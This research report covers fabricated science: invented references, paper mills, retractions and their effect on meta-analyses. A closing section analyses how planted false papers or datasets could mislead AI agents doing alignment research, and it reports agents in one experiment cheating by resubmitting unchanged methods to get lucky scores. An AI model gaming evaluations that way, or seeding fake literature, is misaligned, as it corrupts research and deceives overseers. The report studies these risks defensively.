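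These references are spread over many papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed the search rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed rose by only 0.018 points. If a few careless or dishonest authors were responsible, the team would have found more papers with mostly invented references. Authors probably accept a chatbot's list of suggestions and miss the one or two that aren't real.

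Checks before publication catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When preprints from the biology server bioRxiv later appeared in journals, 85% of their invented references were still there.

An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues found the same trend in biomedical papers. They identified about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 57 per 10,000 in early 2026, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. Fewer papers are affected than these rates suggest, because one paper can contain several invented references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 277 papers was affected, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. *Biomedical Reference Generation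 Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an extreme case, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were invented.

The two studies' totals differ widely. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in biomedical papers from just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The methods explain at least some of the gap. Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* audit left out references without a standard identifier, which invented references often lack, and Practical Neurology notes that they did not measure how many fakes they missed. Zhao and colleagues counted every title they couldn't find, then subtracted the rate at which titles couldn't be found in earlier years.

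Phantom references are rare enough that detection errors can easily outnumber them. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. When its authors checked the source files of 50 surveys, they found a rate of about 0.14%. The original figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

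Invented references scattered across many papers should do much less harm to a literature synthesis than a batch of fake papers on one gene. At the *Lancet* audit's rate for early 2026, a topic with 30 papers would have about a one-in-ten chance of including a paper with an invented reference. The reference has no text for a search to retrieve, and the rest of the paper may be sound. But other authors may copy the reference. Topaz told HealthDay in a statement that other papers were already citing some of the invented works, which makes them look more real. Neither audit measured whether invented references are more common on narrow topics, but it seems plausible, since a chatbot may be more likely to make up papers on a subject when its training data included few real ones.

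### AI-written papers on Google Scholar

Whole papers written by chatbots are more clustered than scattered errors but less so than a concentrated flood. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* describes a search for two phrases common in early ChatGPT output, including "as of my last knowledge update". The search found 227 papers, 139 of which appeared to use the chatbot deceptively or without disclosing it. Only 19 of the 139 were in journals that the main academic indexes cover. Most of the rest were in lesser journals, and some were student papers or working papers.

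The papers covered broad subjects, including computing (32 papers), the environment (27) and health (20), and several titles combined fashionable general terms. A vague paper on AI and sustainability is one of thousands a search could return, so it is unlikely to change an answer. But Google Scholar listed these papers alongside reputable ones and had no filter for peer review. Many of the papers were also online in multiple copies. The 20 health papers appeared at 46 web addresses, so a system that didn't recognise duplicates might count one paper two or three times.

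The sample can't show how common such papers are, because it includes only those whose authors carelessly left the phrase in. Such phrases are typical of models from several years ago, so a similar search today would miss almost all fake papers. Searching for general signs of AI writing wouldn't help much either. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed such signs, so most papers flagged this way would be real research.

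### What a detector can do for a flooded topic

A detector's value depends on how many of the papers it checks are fake. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of genuine papers (its specificity). The table shows its average results on two sets of 100 papers.

| | 2 fakes, 98 genuine papers | 50 fakes, 50 genuine papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 1.8 | 45 |
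| Genuine papers flagged | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Flags that are correct | 27% | 95% |
| Share of fakes after removing flagged papers | 0.2% | 9.5% |

With two fakes in the set, nearly three-quarters of the flagged papers are genuine. With 50, almost every flagged paper is fake, but so are about one in ten of the papers that remain. A user who knew only how often the flags were correct would therefore have the most confidence in the set that remained most contaminated.

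Scancar and colleagues similarly calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 70% of their own model's flags would be correct. Three journals now use the model to screen submissions, but only to prompt people to look more closely. They don't tell authors about a flag in case mills learn to avoid detection.

Screening works better on a flooded narrow topic than on a large one. On a topic with 10 fakes and 20 genuine papers, the detector would flag nine fakes and one genuine paper on average. Removing them would cut the share of fakes from a third to 5%, and a specialist could check all ten in a few days. On a topic with 10 fakes and 20,000 genuine papers, it would flag the same nine fakes along with 1,000 genuine papers. Checking them all would be a lot of work for little benefit, because the ten fakes would hardly affect the overall findings.

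These averages assume that the detector's mistakes on different papers are independent. But papers from one mill share a template, so a detector that doesn't recognise the template may miss the whole batch. If it recognises nine templates in ten, nine out of ten flooded topics lose almost all their fakes, while the tenth keeps all of them. If the detector missed the template in the 30-paper topic and removed one genuine paper by mistake, the share of fakes would rise slightly, to 34%, and the user would think that the literature had passed a check.

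Combining detectors that look for different things reduces this risk. The text model used by Scancar and colleagues had no information about DNA or RNA sequences, yet it flagged 425 of 567 cancer papers that Park and colleagues had identified from wrong sequences alone. It missed the other 142, which the sequence check had caught.

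## Retraction records and recalculated meta-analyses

A retraction is stronger evidence than a detector's flag that a paper is unreliable, because the journal has examined the paper. Retractions also let researchers measure how much the retracted studies changed a published meta-analysis, by removing them and recalculating the result.

### What the Retraction Watch Database contains

The main public list of retractions is the Retraction Watch Database. For each paper it gives the dates of publication and retraction, the subject, the authors' countries and institutions, and one or more reasons from a set of 111 codes. It also includes milder notices, such as corrections and expressions of concern, which journals often issue while they investigate. By February 2026 it listed more than 63,000 retracted articles, according to TU Hamburg (2026).

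The Retraction Watch Database is incomplete. When Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, bought it in 2023, the database held 43,000 retractions and Crossref's own records held 14,000. Together they covered about 50,000 different retractions, so about half of those in Crossref's records were missing from the database. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* counts more than 130,000 records in a rival database, but that total includes withdrawn papers and draws on many more sources, so the gap doesn't show how many retractions the Retraction Watch Database lacks.

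Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found that the median delay between publication and retraction was 1.3 to 2.6 years at seven of the ten publishers. It was 41 days at the engineering society IEEE and 4.3 years at PLoS. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite a 2013 study that found an average delay of about 34 months. They add that the delay can exceed ten years for authors with many retractions. Even an AI tool that checked every source against a perfect list of retractions would therefore treat many fakes as sound for their first year or two. These figures also leave out the fakes that journals never retract.

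### How mass retractions distort the counts

Two of the ten publishers, Hindawi and IEEE, issued 47% of the 46,087 retractions that Oppenlaender analysed. Hindawi retracted about 320 papers in every 10,000, compared with four at Elsevier. Most of Hindawi's retractions came in 2022 and 2023, after Wiley had bought the company and investigations had exposed large numbers of papers from paper mills.

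Mass retractions can make a whole field look bad. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* counted 2,816 retractions up to May 2022. More than 1,200 of them, over 40%, came from a single 2011 conference on e-business and e-government.

Retractions also cluster by country. Papers with authors in China made up 65% of the retractions at the ten publishers but only about 16.5% of their publications. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* cites higher retraction rates for Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Russia than for China.

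### Do retractions cluster on narrow topics?

Retraction rates differ only modestly between broad categories. In *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, cancer had the highest rate of any disease category, at 13.1 per 10,000 papers, about twice the PubMed average.

Retraction rates differ more when researchers divide the literature into narrower topics. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) sorted nearly 42 million articles from 2000 to 2024 into topics at three levels of detail and found an overall rate of 11.8 retractions per 10,000 articles.

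| Level of detail | Number of topics | Average papers per topic | A topic with a very high rate | Retractions per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 10 | 4.2 million | Electrical engineering and computer science | 34 |
| Middle level | 326 | 129,000 | Human-computer interaction | 899 |
| Finest level | 2,478 | 17,000 | AI-enhanced learning | About 3,500 |

AI-enhanced learning accounts for about 94% of retractions in human-computer interaction, the topic it belongs to. Anyone who looked only at the retraction rate for computer science would miss a small area in which journals had retracted about a third of the papers.

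But a few journals, rather than the subject, may have caused the retractions. About 94% of the retracted papers on human-computer interaction involved fake peer review, in which someone supplies bogus referees' reports. Five of the papers published in 2018 were retracted, compared with 1,626 of the 3,445 published in 2022, the year most affected by Hindawi's mass retractions. Zhou and colleagues didn't break the topic down by publisher, so they can't rule out that explanation.

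Non-coding RNA is a better example of a subject that attracts fake papers. It made up 0.39% of publications but 6.7% of retractions, and nearly half of its retracted papers had links to paper mills. Richardson and colleagues found the same concentration when they compared similar areas of RNA biology.

In *The landscape of biomedical research*, González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) used a language model to convert 21 million PubMed abstracts into numbers, then drew a map that places similar abstracts close together. In one small region, journals had retracted 45 of 422 papers, nearly 190 times the average rate on the map. Many titles there followed one formula, in which a named microRNA does something by targeting a named gene in bone cancer.

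The team examined 25 unretracted papers from this region. The papers had similar titles, structure and figures, and 24 had authors at Chinese hospitals. This doesn't prove that they are fake, but the true share of fakes could be far higher than 45 in 422. When the Retraction Watch Database became public, the team found another 3,572 retracted papers, mostly in areas of the map it had already marked as suspicious.

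The map may exaggerate how tightly fakes cluster by subject, because papers written from one template are similar in wording as well as topic. The distinction may not matter for an AI system. OpenScholar also searches by text similarity, so it would probably retrieve this same group of papers for a question about microRNAs in bone cancer.

These studies show that retractions can concentrate heavily in a narrow topic, but they don't show that narrow topics usually have higher retraction rates. Rates vary more among small groups than large ones, so the smallest topics will tend to include both the highest and the lowest rates. Zhou and colleagues found that high rates coincided with rapid growth, but they didn't test the effect of topic size. Even their narrowest topics average 17,000 papers, about 550 times as many as PubMed has on the median human gene.

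### Retractions depend on someone acting

A low retraction rate can mean that a topic is sound, or that nobody has checked it. Park and colleagues looked for notices of any kind on three of their sets of gene papers with wrong sequences. They found them on 13 of the 75 papers about knocking down particular genes, but on only one of 31 about miR-145 and one of 51 about two cancer drugs. Earlier work had raised suspicions about most of the genes in the first set, which may explain the difference. An AI tool that removed every paper with a notice would still have kept 142 of the 157.

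Papers on non-coding RNA draw far more criticism, but journals are slow to retract them too. Zhou and colleagues note that readers have raised concerns on the review site PubPeer about over 9,000 papers in the field, while journals have retracted about 3,000. They also point to research on cardiac stem cells, where the fraud is well known but the expected wave of retractions hasn't come.

Publishers also set different standards for retraction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls its own threshold "extremely high". Of its 354 retractions, 348 relate to one incident in 2021, which leaves six in a catalogue of more than 600,000 publications. Oppenlaender found none for plagiarism or misconduct. ACM also keeps works it has removed in an archive that outsiders can't check.

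### What happens when researchers remove the retracted trials

The largest study of the damage retracted trials do to meta-analyses is VITALITY, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The team identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and searched more than 82,000 citations for systematic reviews (reviews that set out to find every study on a question) that had pooled results from any of these trials. They found 847 such reviews, containing 4,095 meta-analyses that included a retracted trial. The team reproduced the published results of 3,902 of these meta-analyses, then recalculated them without the retracted trials.

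| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Direction and significance both changed | 3.9% |

About four in five of the recalculated meta-analyses kept both the direction and the significance of their results. The typical meta-analysis included one retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of the trials it pooled.

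The worst cases were those with little other evidence. One meta-analysis of four trials suggested that ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, helped patients walk further, though the result was not significant. After Xu and colleagues removed two retracted trials, the other two showed that patients on the drugs walked significantly shorter distances. In a comparison of two nausea drugs, 16 of the 19 trials were retracted, and the apparent difference between the drugs disappeared when those trials were removed.

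In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, so no evidence remained. Xu and colleagues seem to have counted these cases as changes in both direction and significance. If so, these meta-analyses make up most of the last row of the table.

### Were small meta-analyses more fragile?

Retracted trials distorted results more in meta-analyses that pooled fewer studies. The odds that the effect would reverse direction were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of ten trials as for one of 20 or more (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.4). If 4% of the large ones reversed, about 10% of those with ten trials would. Xu and colleagues excluded meta-analyses with no remaining trials from this calculation, so those cases didn't inflate the result.

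This is one of the best tests of the hypothesis so far, because about 85% of the affected meta-analyses contained exactly one retracted trial. The number of retracted trials was therefore nearly constant while the number of other studies varied. The result agrees with the earlier pooling example.

However, removing any trial, even a sound one, disturbs a small meta-analysis more than a large one. Suppose five equally large trials give a p-value of 0.036, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Removing one trial whose result equals the average leaves the estimated effect unchanged, but the p-value rises to 0.06 because there is less data. With 20 trials, it rises only to 0.041. This must explain some of the changes in VITALITY. To measure the extra harm from bad trials, Xu and colleagues would have needed to remove a sound trial of similar size from each meta-analysis and compare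 the results.

They compared trials retracted over data problems with trials retracted for other reasons, which might have served as a rough control. But the percentages and confidence intervals for the second group are identical to those for a different subgroup, meta-analyses of treatment benefits. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison is unreliable.

A smaller study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* covered reviews from 25 leading medical journals. The researchers found 50 reviews that included retracted studies and recalculated 166 meta-analyses, according to CRESS, the French research centre that led the study. Statistical significance changed in 18 of the meta-analyses, according to the medical reference site GPnotebook. That is about 11%, compared with 16% in VITALITY.

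Both studies probably underestimate the total damage, because they removed only retracted trials. BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions* describes retractions as a small part of a much larger problem. Mo and colleagues cite an audit of 153 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, in which editors examined individual patient data and found false data in 44% of the trials. Readers of published trials rarely see individual patient data.

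### From human reviewers to AI systems

An AI system that runs a full systematic review would face the same problem as the human reviewers in VITALITY. It would try to include every eligible trial, so the share of bad trials in the literature would carry over into the pooled result. The finding applies less well to an assistant that reads only ten passages, because its search might miss a retracted trial or rank it first, and its answer might not reflect the average of the evidence.

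AI systems could do better than people at noticing existing retractions. Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they pooled. A program could have checked every reference in seconds and repeated the check whenever someone asked the question again, whereas a published review stays as it is.

But a retracted trial can also reach an AI system through a review that includes it. The review has usually not been retracted, so filters such as the one Consensus added would let it through. A search tool may rank it highly because reviews often attract many citations. An assistant that removed the two retracted trials of ACE inhibitors could still find and repeat the old pooled result.

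The same result can also reach clinical guidelines. Xu and colleagues traced 68 reviews with seriously distorted results to 157 guideline documents. A guideline can cite such a review without making wrong recommendations. One guideline on nausea after surgery, for instance, cited the review that compared the two drugs but didn't use the affected result.

### Telling the authors is not enough

Mo and colleagues cite a randomised trial that tested whether emails could get reviews corrected. Its researchers identified 88 reviews and guidelines that cited 27 retracted trials by one research group, mainly on preventing fractures. For 86 of these publications, they emailed the authors up to three times. Half replied, but after a year only nine of the publications had a published letter, notice or retraction. Copying in the journal's editor made no measurable difference.

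Some authors replied that their review was too old to be worth correcting, or that they lacked the resources to redo the analysis. Others objected that the retraction had come after they published. Even when a correction appeared, the original review often did not link to it, so a reader or an AI system that found the review would not have seen the correction.

The case is also an example of concentrated flooding by a single group. The researchers judged that removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of 45 of the 88 publications, a much higher proportion than in VITALITY. The two proportions aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers mostly relied on their own judgement instead of recalculating. But other scientists had run few comparable trials, and those were small, which would explain the higher proportion and fits the hypothesis well.

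Nearly half of these publications had formally graded the quality of the trials. Most of the grades were good, and no reviewer recorded doubts about whether the trials were genuine. The usual grading systems assess the methods a trial reports, so a fabricated trial can get a good grade if its reported methods are sound.

### A continuously updated collection

In *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, a 2025 comment in *Nature*, Reynolds and other Cambridge researchers argue that many of the AI tools now in development won't be enough to keep reviews reliable. According to the University of Cambridge summary, they propose a network of "living" evidence databases. AI systems, overseen by people, would continuously collect and screen the studies on a whole subject instead of writing a new review for each question. When a study turned out to be compromised, the databases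 would remove it and recalculate every result that depended on it.

No single organisation would run the network. In *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?*, Madhavapeddy guesses that it will use the AT Protocol, the open standard behind the social network Bluesky, because the protocol makes it convenient to verify identities across separate systems. This could also help users check who had added or removed a study.

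The proposal would address the failure the email trial exposed, because corrections would no longer depend on busy authors reopening old work. It would also help on narrow topics, where a new review may not appear for a decade. However, the databases could remove a fake paper only after someone identified it, and somebody would have to pay for human oversight of subjects that few people study.

### Checking trials before pooling them

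Reviewers can also look for signs of fraud themselves, without waiting for a journal to act. The INSPECT-SR tool gives them 21 checks for judging whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. Cochrane, the best-known producer of systematic reviews in medicine, backed its development and endorsed it in October 2025. Cochrane recommends using it before extracting data, so that reviewers don't waste effort on trials they will later reject.

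For an update of a Cochrane review on ivermectin for treating Covid-19, the reviewers used an older set of checks. They checked each trial for retraction, advance registration, ethical approval, a plausible team of authors, adequate reporting and plausible results, and excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials. The remaining trials showed no clear effect on deaths, and Mo and colleagues report that the exclusions materially changed the review's conclusions.

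These checks take a lot of work, and reviewers often lack the time and training for them. Mo and colleagues propose using AI to flag the trials that most need a closer look, and leaving the decision to people. They warn that poorer institutions may not be able to afford the software and expertise. They also expect fabricators to adapt. A forger who invents plausible patients and calculates the statistics correctly can already pass the main statistical tests.

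Strict checks also exclude sound trials. A small team in a poor country may have failed to register an honest study, and on a narrow topic that study could be a large part of the evidence. Losing some genuine trials can still be worthwhile if the checks remove enough fakes. In the pooling example, five genuine trials found no effect and two fakes raised the average to 0.23 standard deviations. If the checks removed 90% of fakes and 20% of genuine trials at random, about four genuine trials would remain and the error would fall to about 0.03 on average. The trade-off gets worse if the checks exclude genuine trials for reasons related to their results, such as by treating every surprising finding as implausible.

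Outside clinical trials, reviewers have less to check. A study of GPR137 in cancer cells has no patients and normally no public registration, so many of the questions in INSPECT-SR don't apply. The closest equivalents are checks on the materials, such as the sequence check Park and colleagues used.

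## What the evidence implies for automated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. AI agents now do some of this research, and they usually start by reading the literature, so false papers could mislead them. No published experiment seems to have planted false papers or datasets where an alignment research agent would find them. Any estimate of the danger must therefore be inferred from how these agents work and from experiments on other subjects.

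### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure covers all of the company's AI research, not just alignment, and relies on ratings by its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of research judgement, in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

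In two experiments, agents carried out alignment research almost from start to finish. In the first, they studied how to use a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers scored 0.23 after a week. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

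The second, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten common failures in small open models, including sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For seven of the failures, 28 researchers also submitted ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

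The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If companies use such methods on their products, an error an agent picks up from the literature could affect a model that millions of people use.

### A literature of preprints and forum posts

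Nobody seems to have counted the papers on each alignment subtopic, as researchers can for genes using PubMed. The ten failures in the second experiment are all widely studied. But each includes much narrower questions, such as whether one monitoring technique can detect one kind of deception, and some of these probably have only a handful of papers.

Much of the literature is published outside journals. Of the 66 works that Chen and colleagues cite, 49 are listed as arXiv preprints, ten are blog posts, technical reports, software or similar material, and only seven are listed with a conference or workshop. The unreviewed share is smaller than these counts suggest, because authors often cite the preprint of a paper that later passed peer review. But some of the informal material matters a lot. Part of the team's test for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success,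 comes from a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers.

These sites have no close equivalent to a retraction. Authors can withdraw an arXiv paper, but earlier versions stay online. They can edit or delete a forum post, and readers can criticise it in the comments. These remedies depend on the author cooperating or a reader noticing the problem, and they leave few records that a filter like the one at Consensus could use. Even when a reader does criticise a claim, a search tool that splits pages into passages might retrieve the claim without the criticism.

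### Rules on AI-written papers and posts

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year, as Gault (2026) recounts.

| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must first pass peer review elsewhere |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author, not just an academic email address |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year ban |
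| October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers a month and have three under consideration at once |

The first rule, set out in *Attention Authors* (2025), requires review and position papers to have been accepted by a journal or conference. According to The Decoder, it followed what arXiv called a flood of these papers, many of them AI-generated. That is the moderators' account, not a measured rate. Machine-written surveys are a particular risk for research agents because an agent new to a subject is likely to look for a survey, and one careless survey can repeat the claims of many bad papers. Ordinary research papers still need no peer review, as 404 Media clarified in a correction.

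The one-year ban applies only to blatant cases. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references that don't exist or a leftover note to fill in the real numbers. A careful fake would contain neither. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Richardson, who led the survey of paper mills, questions whether even the blatant cases can all be punished, since thousands of manuscripts a year may contain invented references.

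arXiv introduced its submission limit in response to volume. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and calls the limit a stopgap. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same period. Total submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month with the limit (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

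A limit per person does little to prevent concentrated flooding. One submitter can still post 24 papers a year, which may be more than the whole literature on a narrow alignment question. Gault notes that arXiv told authors it was seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and such papers could flood a small topic without anyone intending it. Avasthi objects that the limit holds back honest scientists who work quickly with AI, and that rejected papers count towards it. If so, the limit could also mean fewer genuine papers on a topic that depends on one or two productive authors.

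LessWrong, the forum that shares its software and many posts with the AI Alignment Forum, has a stricter policy on writing. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, from early 2026, requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks. The site automatically rejects posts if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. But the rule doesn't cover the evidence in a post. It exempts code, as well as facts and arguments that an author found with AI help and wrote up personally. A person could describe an invented experiment in their own words without breaking any rule about AI.

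The detector also misses some AI-assisted text. In the comments, the researcher Neel Nanda listed four posts written with substantial AI help, and a moderator replied that all four had scored zero. The moderators did not object to those posts, since Nanda had dictated the drafts and edited the results, but someone with worse motives could presumably get the same score.

In July 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, which also publishes work on AI safety, began scanning every post and labeling how much AI writing it contains, so authors no longer have to disclose it (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). An agent could read the label but couldn't tell from it whether the results were real.

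### Where false papers could enter an automated study

Suppose three genuine papers found mixed results for an obscure monitoring method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Five fabricated papers then claim that it catches almost every lie, so fakes make up 63% of the literature on the method. The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows where an automated study might go wrong, although their agents looked for training methods rather than monitors.

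The first step is choosing a question. In that experiment, people chose the failures and the tests, so false papers had little chance to influence the choice of question. An agent with more freedom might read the five reports, conclude that monitoring for deception was solved, and work on something else.

Reading prior work is the step most exposed to fake papers. Four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey, with an entry for each method explaining why it works and how to reproduce it. Five researcher agents read this survey before making their proposals, and could add their own entries. If a librarian accepted the fabricated reports, all five researchers would start with the same mistake and see what looked like repeated confirmation of it.

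Next, each researcher agent ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper on its first choice, citing at least five works. One AI monitor checked that the code obeyed the rules, and another checked that the code matched the description. Neither was responsible for checking whether the cited works were sound, so an agent could cite five fabricated reports and pass.

False datasets could also enter the research at the design stage. About 88% of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed used a public dataset. In the trial with Claude Sonnet 5, the winning solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets. A few hundred false examples would be a noticeable share of a set that small, though they would be a tiny share of a large model's training data.

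Running the test is the safest step because fake papers can't change a score. The agents handed each trained model to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions. However, the benchmark itself could be fake. If the fabricated reports came with a dataset designed to make the monitor look good, an agent that tested the monitor on it would confirm the reports' claim.

The team checked its benchmarks by inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each. That should expose a crude fake but could miss a subtle one. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong labels about 28% of the time.

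In the last step, the agent interprets its results. If the monitor fails on sound data, the agent has to decide whether the published claim is false or its own code is faulty, and five reports of success would suggest that the code is at fault. It might then keep adjusting the method or repeat the test until it got a lucky score. Some agents relied on luck even without false papers to encourage them. The team caught 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would improve its score.

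### Why the danger may be smaller than in biology

The strongest reason for optimism is that many alignment results are cheap to check. Each method in the main experiment trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI work. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, or about $6 for each of 150 methods. Testing the fabricated monitor might cost a similar amount, whereas laboratory work on a gene can take years.

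Agents also changed methods when their results didn't support their first choice. On jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, they mostly used one kind of training at first, then switched to another around the middle of the run because it scored better. Many such comparisons would probably expose a false claim that a method works.

Laboratories also have evidence that outsiders can't contaminate by publishing fake papers. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents and tested the winning methods in simulated conversations that another model invented. About 74% of the methods trained partly on the target model's own outputs. In one comparison, cutting the agents off from the internet did no detectable harm as long as they had a literature review from before the run. A laboratory could have people check that review once, then run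 the agents offline to keep new fakes out.

Finally, alignment is a small field, so specialists might be suspicious of five reports from unknown authors, and newcomers to arXiv need someone to endorse them. These protections may be weaker than they sound because the field is also young. The 28 experienced researchers in the comparison had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. An agent also won't have information about which researchers are trusted unless someone provides it.

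### Why cheap reruns may not be enough

An agent that checks a false paper by rerunning its experiment on the paper's own benchmark could get a misleading success. Something similar happened when a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads). Their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimised for, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other.

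Results from small models may not hold for large ones. The near-perfect score in the weak-to-strong experiment came from small open models, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the approach on a production model. A sound method could also fail in a small test, so a $6 test wouldn't settle whether a method works on large models.

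Larger tests need much more compute. In two further trials, Chen and colleagues gave each of 12 agents eight GPUs for a week. If those GPUs ran constantly, each trial used about 16,000 GPU-hours. The first trial scored 340 models, or about 47 GPU-hours per model, nearly a hundred times as much as in the main experiment. The team expects some harder failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so reruns would need even more compute.

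Some claims have no clear test to rerun. A training method for a known failure can be scored on a benchmark, but a monitor is most useful for catching deception that nobody has found yet, and the team points out that new or rare failures lack benchmarks. The team also cites Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement could let errors through. False papers would probably do more harm on those tasks too, because the agent would have to rely more on what others had written.

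Even when experiments are easy to rerun, agents have to decide what to test, and the literature strongly influences that choice. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed the approach of a single 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. Starting the agents from five different human ideas added variety, but it was gone after about 20 methods. People may follow the literature just as closely. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea used the same basic mechanism.

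The agents' preference for dominant papers weakens the hypothesis for well-studied topics but supports it for obscure ones. On a well-studied failure, the agents already favour a dominant paper and might never try the ideas in a few fake ones. An obscure monitoring method may have no dominant paper, so five fabricated reports could become the dominant literature.

Fabricated negative results may be the more serious problem. If fake papers report that the monitor works, an agent will probably test it and may discover that it doesn't. If they report that it fails, the agent has good reason to work on something else, and other agents that read them will make the same choice. No later result then contradicts the fakes.

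One of the team's experiments gives a rough idea of the possible harm. On sycophancy, unrestricted agents closed 26.4% of the gap to a perfect score. When the team allowed only plain training on example answers, with freely constructed data, the best result was 4.5%. Allowing one more technique, which trains a model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, raised it to 18.7%. If false papers had persuaded the agents that this technique was useless, they might have lost much of their progress without noticing. But the team banned the other techniques outright, whereas agents that merely doubted a technique might still have tried it. Each figure also comes from a single run.

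A rule that makes agents try unusual methods might reduce this risk. In another test, when the team accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the best score on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, and the best score on power seeking stayed at 41%. In the simulated conversations, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A laboratory could also spend a small share of its computing budget retesting published failures, choosing some at random so that the selection doesn't depend entirely on the literature.

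A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because the team has already had agents work offline from a fixed literature review. Someone could add the same number of false entries to a review of a narrow method and a review of a well-studied one, then compare the agents' choices and hidden test scores with those from clean reviews. The test would need many repeats, because adding a review in the existing comparison raised the score from 20.7% to 29.4%, and scores from runs with the same setup could differ by more than that.
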